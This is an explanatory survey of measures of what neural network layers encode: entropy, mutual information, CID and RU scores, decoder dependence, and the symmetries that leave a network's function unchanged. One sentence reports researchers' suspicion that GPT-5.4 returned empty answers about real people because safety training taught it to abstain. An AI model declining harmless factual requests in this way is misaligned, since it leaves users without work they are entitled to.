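# Comparing what neural networks know across layers, architectures and tasks

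## What do "knowledge" and "comparable" mean here?

A knowledge metric scores how much, or what, a neural network encodes at one of its layers. Researchers want such scores because accuracy, the usual measure, only counts how often the final answer is right and doesn't show what happens in the layers before it. They would also like to compare scores across layers, even when the layers belong to networks with different architectures or tasks. How far this works depends on what "knowledge" and "comparable" mean, and the field hasn't agreed on a definition of either.

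### A small network, layer by layer

A small network that sorts photographs into dogs and cats can serve as an example. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, so the network takes in 3,072 numbers. A layer is one step of calculation that multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as turning negative sums into zero. The unit that produces each resulting number is called a neuron. The network's first layer has 1,000 neurons, the second has 200, the third has 50, and the last has two. The last layer produces a score for "dog" and a score for "cat", and the higher score determines the network's answer.

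A layer's feature, also called its activations or representation, is the list of numbers the layer outputs for one input. For example, if a network's third layer has 50 neurons, its feature for one photograph is a list of 50 numbers. Stacking the lists for 500 photographs gives a table with 500 rows and 50 columns, one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than fifty ways to compare networks, uses tables of this kind.

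The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network labelled photographs, measures how far its scores are from the right answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what the second layer should contain; its contents are a by-product of getting the last layer right. Researchers then freeze the network, meaning they stop changing its weights, so a given photograph always produces the same features. A knowledge metric is a measurement on those features.

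### Four stand-ins for a missing definition

There is no accepted way to state what knowledge a neural network's third layer encodes about a photograph. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2024) attributes this to the lack of a mathematical definition of human knowledge, a problem that spans cognitive science, neuroscience and mathematics.

Work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, has the same gap. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, had twenty models list every fact they could about subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, and treated what a model stated as what it knew. They concede that a consensus on practical definitions "has yet to emerge". Asked about 100 real people, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list 32 times. They suspect that safety training taught it to abstain. If so, defining knowledge by what a model states misses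 facts that the network holds.

Other papers define knowledge differently. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) separates explicit knowledge, the questions a model answers correctly with high enough probability on a fixed computing budget, from implicit knowledge, the questions an algorithm could answer given access to the probabilities the model assigns to text. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) defines knowledge as the organized internal representation that a trained model uses to get from inputs to outputs, relative to a task and a data domain. If knowledge is always relative to a task, then a task-agnostic score, which is defined without reference to a particular task's labels, measures something other than knowledge.

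In practice researchers measure stand-ins, and four of them matter here.

One meaning of "knowledge" is the amount of input information that a layer keeps. *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the word in this sense. If repainting the grass behind a dog in any shade leaves the third layer's feature unchanged, that layer has discarded the grass. The paper's two scores, strict information discarding (SID, renamed computational information discarding, or CID, in the 2022 version) and reconstruction uncertainty (RU), build on this idea.

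Knowledge can also mean the information that a predictor can use. To test for it, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, on the network's frozen features and checks whether it can tell, say, floppy ears from pointed ones. Success suggests that the features contain this information in a form the probe can use, provided that the probe did not just memorize its training examples.

Researchers also measure how similar two networks' features are. They give both networks the same photographs and check whether the features arrange them similarly, for instance with two terriers close together and a Siamese cat far away. CKA and RSA are the best-known scores of this type.

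Cheng and colleagues prefer to count patterns they call interactions, which can be counted layer by layer. In their example, a network recognizes a dog partly through the joint presence of eye, nose and mouth. This pattern adds to the score for "dog", and masking any one of the three patches removes the effect.

These stand-ins can give different results. A layer that encrypted the photograph would keep all the information in it, but a simple probe couldn't read any of it. The last layer of the dog-and-cat network does nearly the opposite, keeping almost nothing of the photograph except the answer, which a simple probe can read easily.

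### Amount and similarity

Scores of amount and scores of similarity both return a single number, but the first kind is computed from one layer and the second from two. Kept information, usable information and pattern counts are amounts, while CKA and RSA are similarities. Most of the feature measures that Klabunde and colleagues collect need two feature tables. A smaller group, which they classify as descriptive statistics, describes a single table. One example is intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe the data points.

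Confusing the amount of information in two layers with their similarity leads to bad inferences. Two layers might each keep 100 bits of a photograph, one about the dog and the other about the sofa it lies on, so equal amounts do not imply the same content. Two layers can also have a perfect similarity score when both are useless, because two copies of one untrained network match exactly. Klabunde and colleagues also distinguish representational similarity, which concerns features, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs, and note that networks with similar outputs can have quite different features.

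### Entropy and mutual information

Many scores of amount rest on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x),$$

in units of bits. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability one half, which gives exactly 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The label of a photograph drawn from an equal mix of dogs and cats is a fair coin in this respect, and carries 1 bit.

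Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing on learning another. Suppose that somebody tosses a fair coin out of sight and an assistant calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the call the uncertainty is 1 bit. After it, 0.47 bits remain, so the call carries 0.53 bits about the toss. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, apply the same subtraction to a layer:

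$$MI(X;S) = H(X) - H(X|S).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $S$ is the layer's feature, and $H(X|S)$ is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the feature is known. Guan and colleagues interpret $H(X|S)$ as the information the layer has discarded. Since $H(X)$ is constant for a given set of inputs, the layer that discards the least information also keeps the most.

An assistant who always calls out the opposite of a coin flip's true result conveys the full 1 bit, since a listener only has to reverse the call. Mutual information does not depend on how the message is coded. That makes it attractive for comparing layers, which code things differently, but it also means that a high value doesn't guarantee that anything downstream can decode the message. Mutual information can be computed exactly for a coin, which has two outcomes, but not for a photograph of 3,072 numbers, because nobody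 can write down the probability of every possible photograph given a feature. Every working score of this type is therefore an approximation that relies on assumptions.

### What the scores were supposed to compare

The goal of comparing across layers and networks comes largely from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Guan and colleagues, including Zhang and researchers at Microsoft, set two criteria for a good score.

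They call the first criterion coherency, meaning that a method should give consistent results across neurons, layers and models. Their counterexample is the gradient method, which rates a word as important to a layer if small changes in the word have large effects there. On one language network, this method singled out the third layer only because that layer's weights happened to be large. Ma and colleagues made the criterion more precise by defining a coherent score as one that stays the same when a network is rewritten without changing what it encodes.

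Generality, the other criterion, means that the definition of the score does not depend on a particular architecture or task. Gradient methods need smooth activations, and inversion methods, which reconstruct an image by enlarging a feature map, have no obvious counterpart for sentences. Guan and colleagues chose mutual information because its definition needs few assumptions about the network and because earlier mathematical work had shown that it does not favour relationships of a particular shape.

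Ma and colleagues wrote that their scores should "theoretically" allow researchers to compare layers of one network, different architectures on one task, and networks trained for different tasks. In the running example, researchers could compare the second layer with the third, the whole network with a deeper one that also sorts dogs from cats, or the whole network with one that learned to redraw photographs without labels.

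The 2022 version of the work, *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, is more guarded in places. Ma, Zhang and colleagues list comparisons between layers and between networks, and in real applications they restrict the overall CID score to networks that learned from the same dataset and take inputs of the same size. Elsewhere they still write that their scores allow fair comparison without specific requirements on the task, which is hard to reconcile with that restriction, at least for the overall score.

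### Four conditions for a comparison

Here, two scores are comparable if they are unaffected by irrelevant changes, share a unit, come from the same inputs, and have a baseline that shows what counts as a high value.

A feature can change without changing the network's answers. If we swap two neurons in the second layer of the dog-and-cat network, along with all their weights, every photograph still gets the same answer, but the numbers in the feature are in a different order. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) makes the general point that hidden activations reflect both the network and an arbitrary choice of how to write it down, so a distance between raw activations can register differences that don't affect the function. Deciding which changes are harmless takes some judgement. Rotating a feature is often harmless, but Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word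 features in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", and a rotation would destroy that meaning. A score can also ignore too much. One that was 7 for every layer would be unaffected by any rewriting, but it would be worthless because it couldn't distinguish between layers.

Scores computed with the same formula are not necessarily in the same unit. To measure how far a photograph can vary while the feature stays nearly the same, one must choose how much the feature may change at each layer, and a larger allowance makes any layer appear to discard more information. The 2022 paper by Ma and colleagues criticizes the score of Guan and colleagues for fixing no range for the feature, so that each layer's entropy might cover a different range. Ma and colleagues argue that their own scores are comparable because they are entropies, but the earlier score is also an entropy, so by their own criticism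 being an entropy is not enough.

The inputs must be the same because a feature always describes some input. Klabunde and colleagues define similarity only for tables whose rows come from the same inputs, and they warn that the choice of inputs influences the result. Two networks could look alike on photographs of dogs against a white wall but different on photographs of dogs in a crowded street. Using the same inputs is easy for layers of one network but much harder for networks with different tasks. A network that sorts dogs from cats and one that reads street signs have no natural shared set of photographs, and any choice may favour one of them.

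A score can still mislead when it is reported without context. Cosine similarity, which scores the angle between two lists of numbers, is 0.95 even when the lists are 18 degrees apart. Disagreement on 5% of inputs is small for a task with many difficult classes but large for an easy choice between two. Klabunde and colleagues compared unrelated tables of random numbers using the Procrustes score, which measures the mismatch left after rotating one table onto another, and found that the score rose with the number of columns.

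Probes need a baseline for the same reason. A probe that is right about floppy ears for 80% of dogs does no better than always guessing "floppy" if 80% of the dogs have floppy ears. For claims about particular neurons, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language networks, describes a useful comparison with a second classifier trained on randomly chosen neurons, to see how much worse it does.

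## How is the information kept by a layer measured?

### The dispute over mutual information

The obvious measure of the information a layer keeps is the mutual information between the input and the layer's feature. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby estimated it in 2017 for small networks of up to seven layers to test the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network learns to keep what it needs for the answer and drop the rest. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, write that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases in training. In the fitting phase the layers gained information about the label, and in a longer compression phase they lost information about the input.

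The second finding faces a mathematical objection. A frozen network always turns the same input into the same feature. The 2017 test case had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the input carries 12 bits. If every input produces a different feature, the feature identifies the input and the layer holds all 12 bits, even if the features differ only in the ninth decimal place. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this holds for almost any weights if the activation rule is strictly increasing, as tanh and sigmoid are. The true mutual information therefore cannot fall during training, because it is always 12 bits at every layer, or infinite if the inputs vary continuously.

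The falling values that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported were estimates, made by sorting each neuron's output into bins and treating all outputs in one bin as equal. Wide bins merge features that lie close together. When Goldfeld and colleagues narrowed the bins, the curves converged on the full 12 bits. They concluded that the binned estimate tracks clustering, meaning how tightly a layer packs inputs of the same class. The 2023 review *To Compress or Not to Compress* cites later work that also equates the fall with geometric compression.

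Goldfeld and colleagues addressed this by building noise into the network itself, adding a small random number to each hidden neuron's output. Mutual information then becomes finite and depends on the weights. A network that classifies handwritten digits made about 50 errors with or without light noise, but about 2,200 with heavy noise. Estimating the mutual information takes a lot of computation. In one example, their error bound required four billion samples, but they used four million after checking that more made no difference.

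Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, instead rounded the numbers inside the network, which let them compute the mutual information exactly. The output layer showed a compression phase in every experiment, but whether the hidden layers did depended on the activation function. So binning does not fully explain the 2017 result, but compression does not always occur in hidden layers. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) still describes the cause of the reported compression as debated.

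### CID: how much noise a feature tolerates

Ma and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by working with one photograph at a time. Their measure, computational information discarding (CID), uses a photograph $x$ of $n$ numbers and the feature $f = h(x)$ that it produces at some layer. They add random noise to the photograph and measure how much the feature changes. The more noise a pixel can take without changing the feature much, the more of that pixel's information the layer has discarded.

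The noise on pixel $i$ follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its own standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The entropy of Gaussian noise has a simple formula, and CID is the total over all pixels:

$$\text{CID} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i, \qquad H_i = \log \sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e).$$

The program looks for the values of $\sigma_i$ that make this total as large as possible. Without a limit they would grow forever, so the feature gets a budget for its movement:

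$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f' - f\|^2 \approx \beta\,\delta_f^2.$$

Here $f'$ is the feature of a noisy copy, and the left side is the average squared distance between $f'$ and $f$.

The normaliser $\delta_f^2$ is there because layers work on different scales. A shift of 1 may be huge in one layer and trivial in another whose activations run into the hundreds. Ma and colleagues therefore measure how far the layer's feature moves under tiny, equal noise on every pixel, relative to the size of that noise:

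$$\delta_f^2 = \lim_{\xi \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x + \xi\varepsilon) - f\|^2}{\xi^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The constant $\beta$ then gives every layer the same relative budget. Ma and colleagues set it to $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$. Equal noise with a standard deviation of about 0.012 on every pixel would use this up, since $\sqrt{\beta} \approx 0.012$.

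In practice the program minimizes a loss that combines the two aims:

$$\text{Loss}(\sigma) = \frac{1}{\delta_f^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f' - f\|^2 - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i.$$

The first term penalizes movement of the feature and the second rewards noise. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them, and the researchers adjust it until the feature moves by the allowed amount.

For example, let a layer have two pixels and one neuron, $f = 3x_1 + x_2$. Then $\delta_f^2 = 3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, and with $\beta = 0.2$, chosen for round numbers, the budget is 2. The best solution divides this equally between the pixels, which gives $\sigma_1 = 1/3$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$. The first pixel gets a third as much noise as the second because its weight is three times as large. The two entropies are 0.46 and 2.05 bits, for a total of 2.51 bits. Equal noise on both pixels would use the same budget but give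 a total of 1.77 bits.

The same algebra works for any layer that behaves almost linearly over such small changes, which is an assumption Ma and colleagues make themselves. Let $s_i$ be the distance the feature moves per unit of change in pixel $i$. Then

$$\text{CID} = \text{constant} + \frac{n}{2}\left[\log\left(\text{mean of } s_i^2\right) - \text{mean of } \log s_i^2\right],$$

where the constant depends only on $n$ and $\beta$. The bracket is zero when the layer responds equally to all pixels, and it grows as the responses become more unequal. So, at least under the linear assumption, total CID measures how unevenly a layer relies on the pixels. This is related to how much of the photograph the layer has lost, but it's not the same thing.

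In this formula, changing $\beta$ adds the same amount to every layer's score, so its exact value matters little for rankings. Ma and colleagues saw this in a ResNet, an image network built from repeated blocks. A larger $\beta$ raised CID, but CID still increased from block to block for any fixed $\beta$.

### What a local score avoids, and what it assumes

The objection to mutual information was that two inputs almost never give exactly equal features. CID counts features as equal if they are close enough, so it can vary with the weights. It also needs no probabilities for all possible photographs. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) separates noise built into a network from noise added only for measurement. CID uses the second kind, so it works on an ordinary trained network without retraining. The budget replaces bin width as the setting that researchers have to choose,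 but $\delta_f^2$ improves on bin width by tying the choice to each layer's sensitivity.

CID is not an estimate of mutual information in the usual sense. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues substitute it for $H(X|S)$, the uncertainty about the input given the feature, to connect their work to the information bottleneck. But for a finite set of inputs that all have different features, $H(X|S)$ is zero at every layer, while CID can vary between layers.

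Invertible networks are the clearest example. Their design allows exact recovery of the input from a feature, yet CID can be high for pixels whose influence the network shrinks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that there is no strict way to quantify discarding. They respond that CID concerns a pixel's numerical contribution to the feature or the output, so a pixel with a small contribution counts as discarded even if a decoder could recover it.

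The noise is also independent from pixel to pixel, which real changes to a photograph rarely are. When a cloud covers the sun, for example, thousands of pixels darken together. A layer might discard that change but still respond to independent noise, in which case CID would not detect the information the layer discards. Because the noise is small, CID also describes only how the layer responds to images very similar to one photograph. A pixel in a dog's eye may tolerate a little noise even though painting over the whole eye would change the network's answer.

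### RU: how well a decoder can rebuild the photograph

Reconstruction uncertainty (RU) approaches the layer from the other side. Ma and colleagues train a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the photograph from the layer's feature with the smallest possible squared error. They then let the feature vary within the same kind of budget as before and look at the rebuilt photographs. If $\hat{x}'_i$ is pixel $i$ in such a reconstruction, its contribution to RU is

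$$\hat{H}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - \hat{x}'_i)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e).$$

The program again searches for the noise that makes the total as large as possible. Because the formula compares each reconstruction with the original photograph, it also includes the decoder's errors. A high RU can therefore mean either that the feature has lost the information about the pixel or that the decoder is too weak to recover it.

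Two toy cases from the paper show how CID and RU can differ. In the first, the network gives a weight of zero to one pixel in a photograph of a white wall. That pixel can take any amount of noise, so its CID is infinite. But its RU is low, because its neighbours are all white and a decoder can easily fill it in.

In the second case, the feature is the sum of all the pixels. Every pixel contributes, so none counts as ignored. But countless photographs have the same sum, and no decoder can tell which one was the input, so RU is high.

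The second case also reveals a weakness in CID. The sum keeps a single number, while a layer that copies the photograph keeps all of it. Yet both get the same CID, the lowest possible for that budget, because both respond equally to every pixel. CID misses the difference because it uses independent noise. Raising one pixel and lowering another by the same amount would leave the sum unchanged, but independent noise produces such matched changes only by chance. This is a good reason to report RU next to CID.

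### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues ran their experiments on AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, image networks published between 2012 and 2016. Most of the training used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, or CUB200-2011, a set of bird photographs sorted by species. These networks are small and old by current standards, so the results are best read as tests of the scores.

In one such test, the researchers deliberately damaged VGG-16 and VGG-19 by replacing a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with one that had only four filters. CID rose sharply at that layer. In the 2019 version, Ma and colleagues inserted a narrow block into ResNets and saw a similar jump. The scores can therefore locate a deliberately added bottleneck, which is useful evidence in their favour.

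They also compared classifiers with auto-encoders, which learn to reproduce their input. The auto-encoders used ResNet designs with 20, 32 and 44 layers, and their CID curves looked much like those of the classifiers. This is surprising, because reproducing a photograph requires more information than labelling it. Perhaps the classifiers keep nearly everything until late in the network, or CID may respond more to a network's architecture than to its task. Curves for untrained ResNets would help decide between these explanations.

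Deep networks generally had higher CID and RU than shallow ones. AlexNets trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network, also discarded more information than ordinary AlexNets.

Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, lowered the CID of a VGG-16 trained on birds, with no clear effect on RU. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that a pruned network is worse at removing redundant pixels and therefore more sensitive to noise. To check, they measured the smallest change to an image that pushed it over to a wrong answer:

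| Weights kept | Change in CID, last fully connected layer | Average size of the smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.00276 |
| 38.0% | −0.003 | 0.00281 |
| 12.8% | −0.005 | 0.00254 |
| 8.0% | −0.033 | 0.00109 |

Only the most heavily pruned network clearly supports the link between CID and robustness. The network that kept 38% of its weights had a slightly lower CID than the original but was slightly harder to fool. Removing 92% of the weights probably harms a network in several ways, so the last row doesn't show that the drop in CID caused the loss of robustness.

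In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a larger one. AlexNets that learned from a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34 discarded less information, as measured by CID, than an AlexNet that learned alone. Ma and colleagues present this as a benefit, though they add that preserving more information may make the features more sensitive to noise. Pruning also lowered CID, but there they describe the change as a loss of ability. A lower CID can therefore accompany either a better or a worse network, so CID alone isn't enough to judge a network's quality.

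The localisation results test how well CID identifies which pixels matter. The researchers trained networks on uncropped bird photographs without giving them the bird's location. They then scored several methods by how many pixels inside the bird's bounding box each one marked as important. On ResNet-50, CID scored 0.493, against 0.367 for class activation mapping (CAM), a standard method for highlighting image regions, and 0.355 for its variant Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, CID scored 0.578 and Grad-CAM scored 0.507. CID therefore ranks the pixels within one photograph fairly well. Concentration, the difference between average CID on the background and on the object, relies on this ranking. The results don't show whether the totals of two networks are comparable.

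Ma and colleagues limit comparisons of total CID to networks given the same dataset and input size. Input size matters because CID is a sum over pixels, and a 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 one. Dividing by the number of pixels, as the researchers do in some plots, corrects for this. Differences in the photographs' content are harder to correct for. Any network has far more pixels to ignore when a bird is shown against a wide, empty sky than when it is tightly cropped. The comparison across tasks promised in 2019 is therefore limited to networks that can sensibly take the same pictures, such as a classifier and an auto-encoder.

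### How much depends on the decoder

RU also depends on the decoder. Ma and colleagues argue that RU values remain comparable as long as the decoder's architecture stays the same, and they use one with six residual blocks, the building units of a ResNet. Decoders with six and eight blocks gave similar results, but they are too alike to show what a much weaker or stronger decoder would recover. The decoder's architecture also varies slightly between layers, because layers with smaller feature maps need additional upscaling steps.

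Spiridonov and colleagues examined the decoder problem more closely in October 2026, using a measure related to RU on nine image networks. They cut the layer's own input into small patches and measured how much of the variation in those patches a decoder could rebuild from the layer's output. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Their main decoder is linear, so it can be solved exactly, without a training process that might fail. They also tried wider, nonlinear decoders on 60 combinations of layer and weights. They had required in advance that further widening make almost no difference in at least 80% of these cases, but only 63% met that criterion. Where a layer compresses its input into fewer numbers, bigger decoders continued to recover more, so the reported values there are lower bounds.

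Differences between reconstruction scores were less sensitive to the choice of decoder than the scores themselves. When Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained layers with random ones, the choice of decoder changed the sign of the difference in only 2 of 20 cases. This suggests that a reconstruction score is safer for comparing two sets of weights in the same layer than for stating how much information a layer keeps.

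The random layers also provide a baseline that CID and RU lack. Averaged over layers, the decoder recovered less with trained weights than with random weights in 10 of 13 models, though most of the gaps were small. In ResNet-50 the average difference was −0.003. Much of a layer's score thus comes from its shape and its input. Four layers in one stage of ResNet-50 have identical dimensions but scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The layer that scored 0.85 had the input patches that varied in the fewest directions, so there was less information to lose than in the other three.

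Spiridonov and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the task. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In the last layer of ResNet-18, the decoder recovered 0.93 of the variation for the ten-class network and only 0.49 for the 100-class network. The average gap between the two networks was 0.060 with the trained weights and 0.057 with random weights in the same positions. The gap therefore seems to come from the output of the earlier layers, and very little from what the layer itself learned.

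### From BERT to large language models

The method behind CID was developed for language. Guan and colleagues added noise to words in 2019, three years before the final version of CID. A language network represents each word as a list of $K$ numbers, called an embedding, and the noise on word $i$ has a single scale $\sigma_i$ for the whole list. The information discarded about that word is

$$H_i = \tfrac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e) + K\log\sigma_i.$$

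The score for a sentence is the sum of its words' scores, which assumes that the words are independent. Words in real sentences depend on each other, for the same reason that neighbouring pixels do.

Guan and colleagues applied the score to four text classifiers, including BERT, an early language network that uses the same transformer design as current chatbots. Given a sentence from a film review, BERT first discarded words such as "to" and "it". It discarded "enough" in its later layers and kept "charm" and "memorable" through the last layer. BERT was also the most accurate of the four, with 93% on film reviews against 82% to 85% for the others. Guan and colleagues credit this partly to its early removal of meaningless words. But only BERT had prior training on large amounts of text, so the comparison can't show that discarding words this way made it more accurate.

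*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the score to show which class a word supports and how words combine into phrases, and built it into a tool for comparing classifiers. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the group that introduced CID, used information discarding to count knowledge points in networks for images, 3D shapes, sentiment and question answering. Nobody appears to have published CID or RU values for a large language model.

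Mutual information would not help there either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models of this type, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same feature at the last word. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from a layer's features by trying candidate words one position at a time. Every layer therefore holds the entire prompt, so mutual information gives all layers the same score. The 2017 estimates faced the same objection, which now has a proof for transformers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that for GPT-2, the recovery has one correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

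Coarser measurements do show differences between layers. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes work by Voita and colleagues, who clustered features before estimating mutual information, much as the 2017 study had used bins. By that measure, deeper layers of transformers keep less information about the input, except in transformers trained to fill in masked words, where mutual information is higher in the top layers.

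Other researchers now apply different entropies to language models, none of which measures how much a layer discards. *Layer by Layer* (2025) uses prompt entropy, which reflects how varied a model's features are across the words of one prompt. Repeating words lowers it sharply in the middle layers. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of the features at a given word position in Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model. This entropy rises with depth, probably because each layer mixes in more information from the preceding words. CID usually rises with depth too, but a higher CID means that the layer has discarded more of its input, whereas the higher entropy in Llama means that the features carry more information.

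## Does the score change when the network's behaviour does not?

Coherency requires a score to stay the same when somebody rewrites a network without changing what it encodes. Such rewrites are easy to make in networks that use ReLU, the rule that turns negative sums into zero and passes positive sums on unchanged. Suppose that a neuron in the second layer of the dog-and-cat network outputs 6 for some photograph, and that a neuron in the third layer multiplies this 6 by a weight of 2 and so receives 12. We now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 4, along with its bias, the constant it adds to its sum. It outputs 24. If we also cut the weight that reads it from 2 to 0.5, the third layer still receives 12. The trick works for every photograph because

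$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

The factor must be positive, since ReLU would set a positive sum to zero if we flipped its sign. Each neuron can have its own factor, so we can freely choose 1,250 factors for the dog-and-cat network, which has 1,250 neurons before its last layer. We can also reorder the neurons within each layer. All the resulting networks give the same answer for every photograph, but their features differ. The same applies to channels in convolutional networks, where a channel is everything that one filter outputs across the image.

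### The VGG-16 test

Ma and colleagues tested their scores this way on a VGG-16 they had trained to classify birds. In pairs of neighbouring convolutional layers, they divided the first layer's weights and biases by 4 and multiplied the second layer's weights by 4. They report that gradient-based maps, including those from Grad-CAM, changed in size, but CID and RU stayed the same.

For CID this follows from the formula. The feature shrinks to a quarter of its size, so its average squared movement falls to a sixteenth. The normaliser $\delta_f^2$ falls by the same factor, so each pixel can receive as much noise as before.

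As printed, the recipe also multiplies the second layer's bias by 4, which would change the output unless that bias is zero. This may be a misprint. The Grad-CAM result is harder to explain. Grad-CAM multiplies activations by averaged gradients, so if the activations fall to a quarter and the gradients grow fourfold, the product should stay the same. Perhaps the code did multiply the second bias, in which case the two networks were not equivalent.

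### Two pixels with unequal scaling

A uniform factor is the easiest case, because a single normaliser can cancel it. The following calculation, which does not come from Ma and colleagues, gives each channel its own factor. Let a layer have two pixels and two channels, with the feature

$$f = (a_1x_1,\; a_2x_2),$$

where all the numbers are positive, so ReLU has no effect. Here $\delta_f^2 = a_1^2 + a_2^2$, and the noise must satisfy

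$$a_1^2\sigma_1^2 + a_2^2\sigma_2^2 = \beta\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2).$$

The total entropy is largest when each pixel uses half of this budget. That gives

$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\sqrt{\frac{\beta(a_1^2+a_2^2)}{2}}, \qquad \text{CID} = \log\frac{\beta\,(a_1^2+a_2^2)}{2a_1a_2} + \log(2\pi e).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose that the next layer adds the channels up and that the network's output is $x_1 + x_2$. Let pixel 1 belong to the object and pixel 2 to the background, so concentration is the second pixel's CID minus the first's, which equals $\log(a_1/a_2)$. Four versions of this network compare as follows:

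| Channel weights | Next layer's weights | Output | Change in CID (nats) | Concentration (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | $x_1+x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | 1/4, 1/4 | $x_1+x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 1/4, 1 | $x_1+x_2$ | $\log(17/8) \approx 0.75$ | $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ |
| 1/4, 1 | 4, 1 | $x_1+x_2$ | $\log(17/8) \approx 0.75$ | $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$ |

The second row repeats the VGG-16 test on a small scale, and CID passes. It fails in the third row, where total CID rises by 0.75 nats although the network computes exactly the same function. Concentration does worse, because it makes the third network seem to focus on the object and the fourth on the background, and a suitable choice of $a_1/a_2$ would give it any other value.

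The example is extreme because each channel responds to only one pixel. If both channels responded equally strongly to both pixels, rescaling one channel would not change CID. In a real network, the size of the effect depends on how much the channels specialise in different pixels, and a test that rescales every channel by the same factor can't measure it.

Ma and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. In an appendix, they concede that their method is "sensitive to the activation magnitude of each feature dimension", and they consider halving the weights of half of a network's filters. They agree that this destroys no information, but defend CID as they do for invertible networks, by arguing that the pixels behind those filters now contribute less to the output. That is reasonable if nothing else changes. But doubling the next layer's weights on those filters restores every pixel's contribution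 to the output, and CID at the halved layer can still change.

RU has a similar weakness. A retrained decoder can undo unequal scaling, but the noise budget still counts movements of the rescaled feature.

### The changes each network allows

Which rewrites are available depends mostly on the activation function. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked this out for several common ones. They look for invertible matrices $A$ that can pass through the activation function $\sigma$, in the sense that

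$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

with some other invertible matrix $B$. They call the set of all such $A$ the intertwiner group. Given a matrix from this group, we can apply $A$ to a layer's weights and biases and $B^{-1}$ to the weights that read it. The feature changes from $f$ to $Bf$ and the output stays the same.

For ReLU, the group consists of the matrices that reorder the channels and multiply each by its own positive factor. The sigmoid allows only reordering. A layer with no activation function allows any invertible matrix. For tanh, the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists reordering and sign flips. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also require all the layers they join to undergo the same change.

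Godfrey and colleagues checked the result for ReLU on a small five-layer image network. They transformed one layer, froze it and everything before it, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. The later layers can exactly undo a reordering and rescaling, but no choice of weights can undo a rotation for every input.

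Godfrey and colleagues also asked how much of the difference between separately trained networks comes from these symmetries. They joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, a procedure called stitching, and allowed only reordering and rescaling of channels at the joint. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% at all but one layer. It fell by almost nothing when they allowed any linear map. So the order and scale of channels account for a good part of the difference between two training runs, but not all of it.

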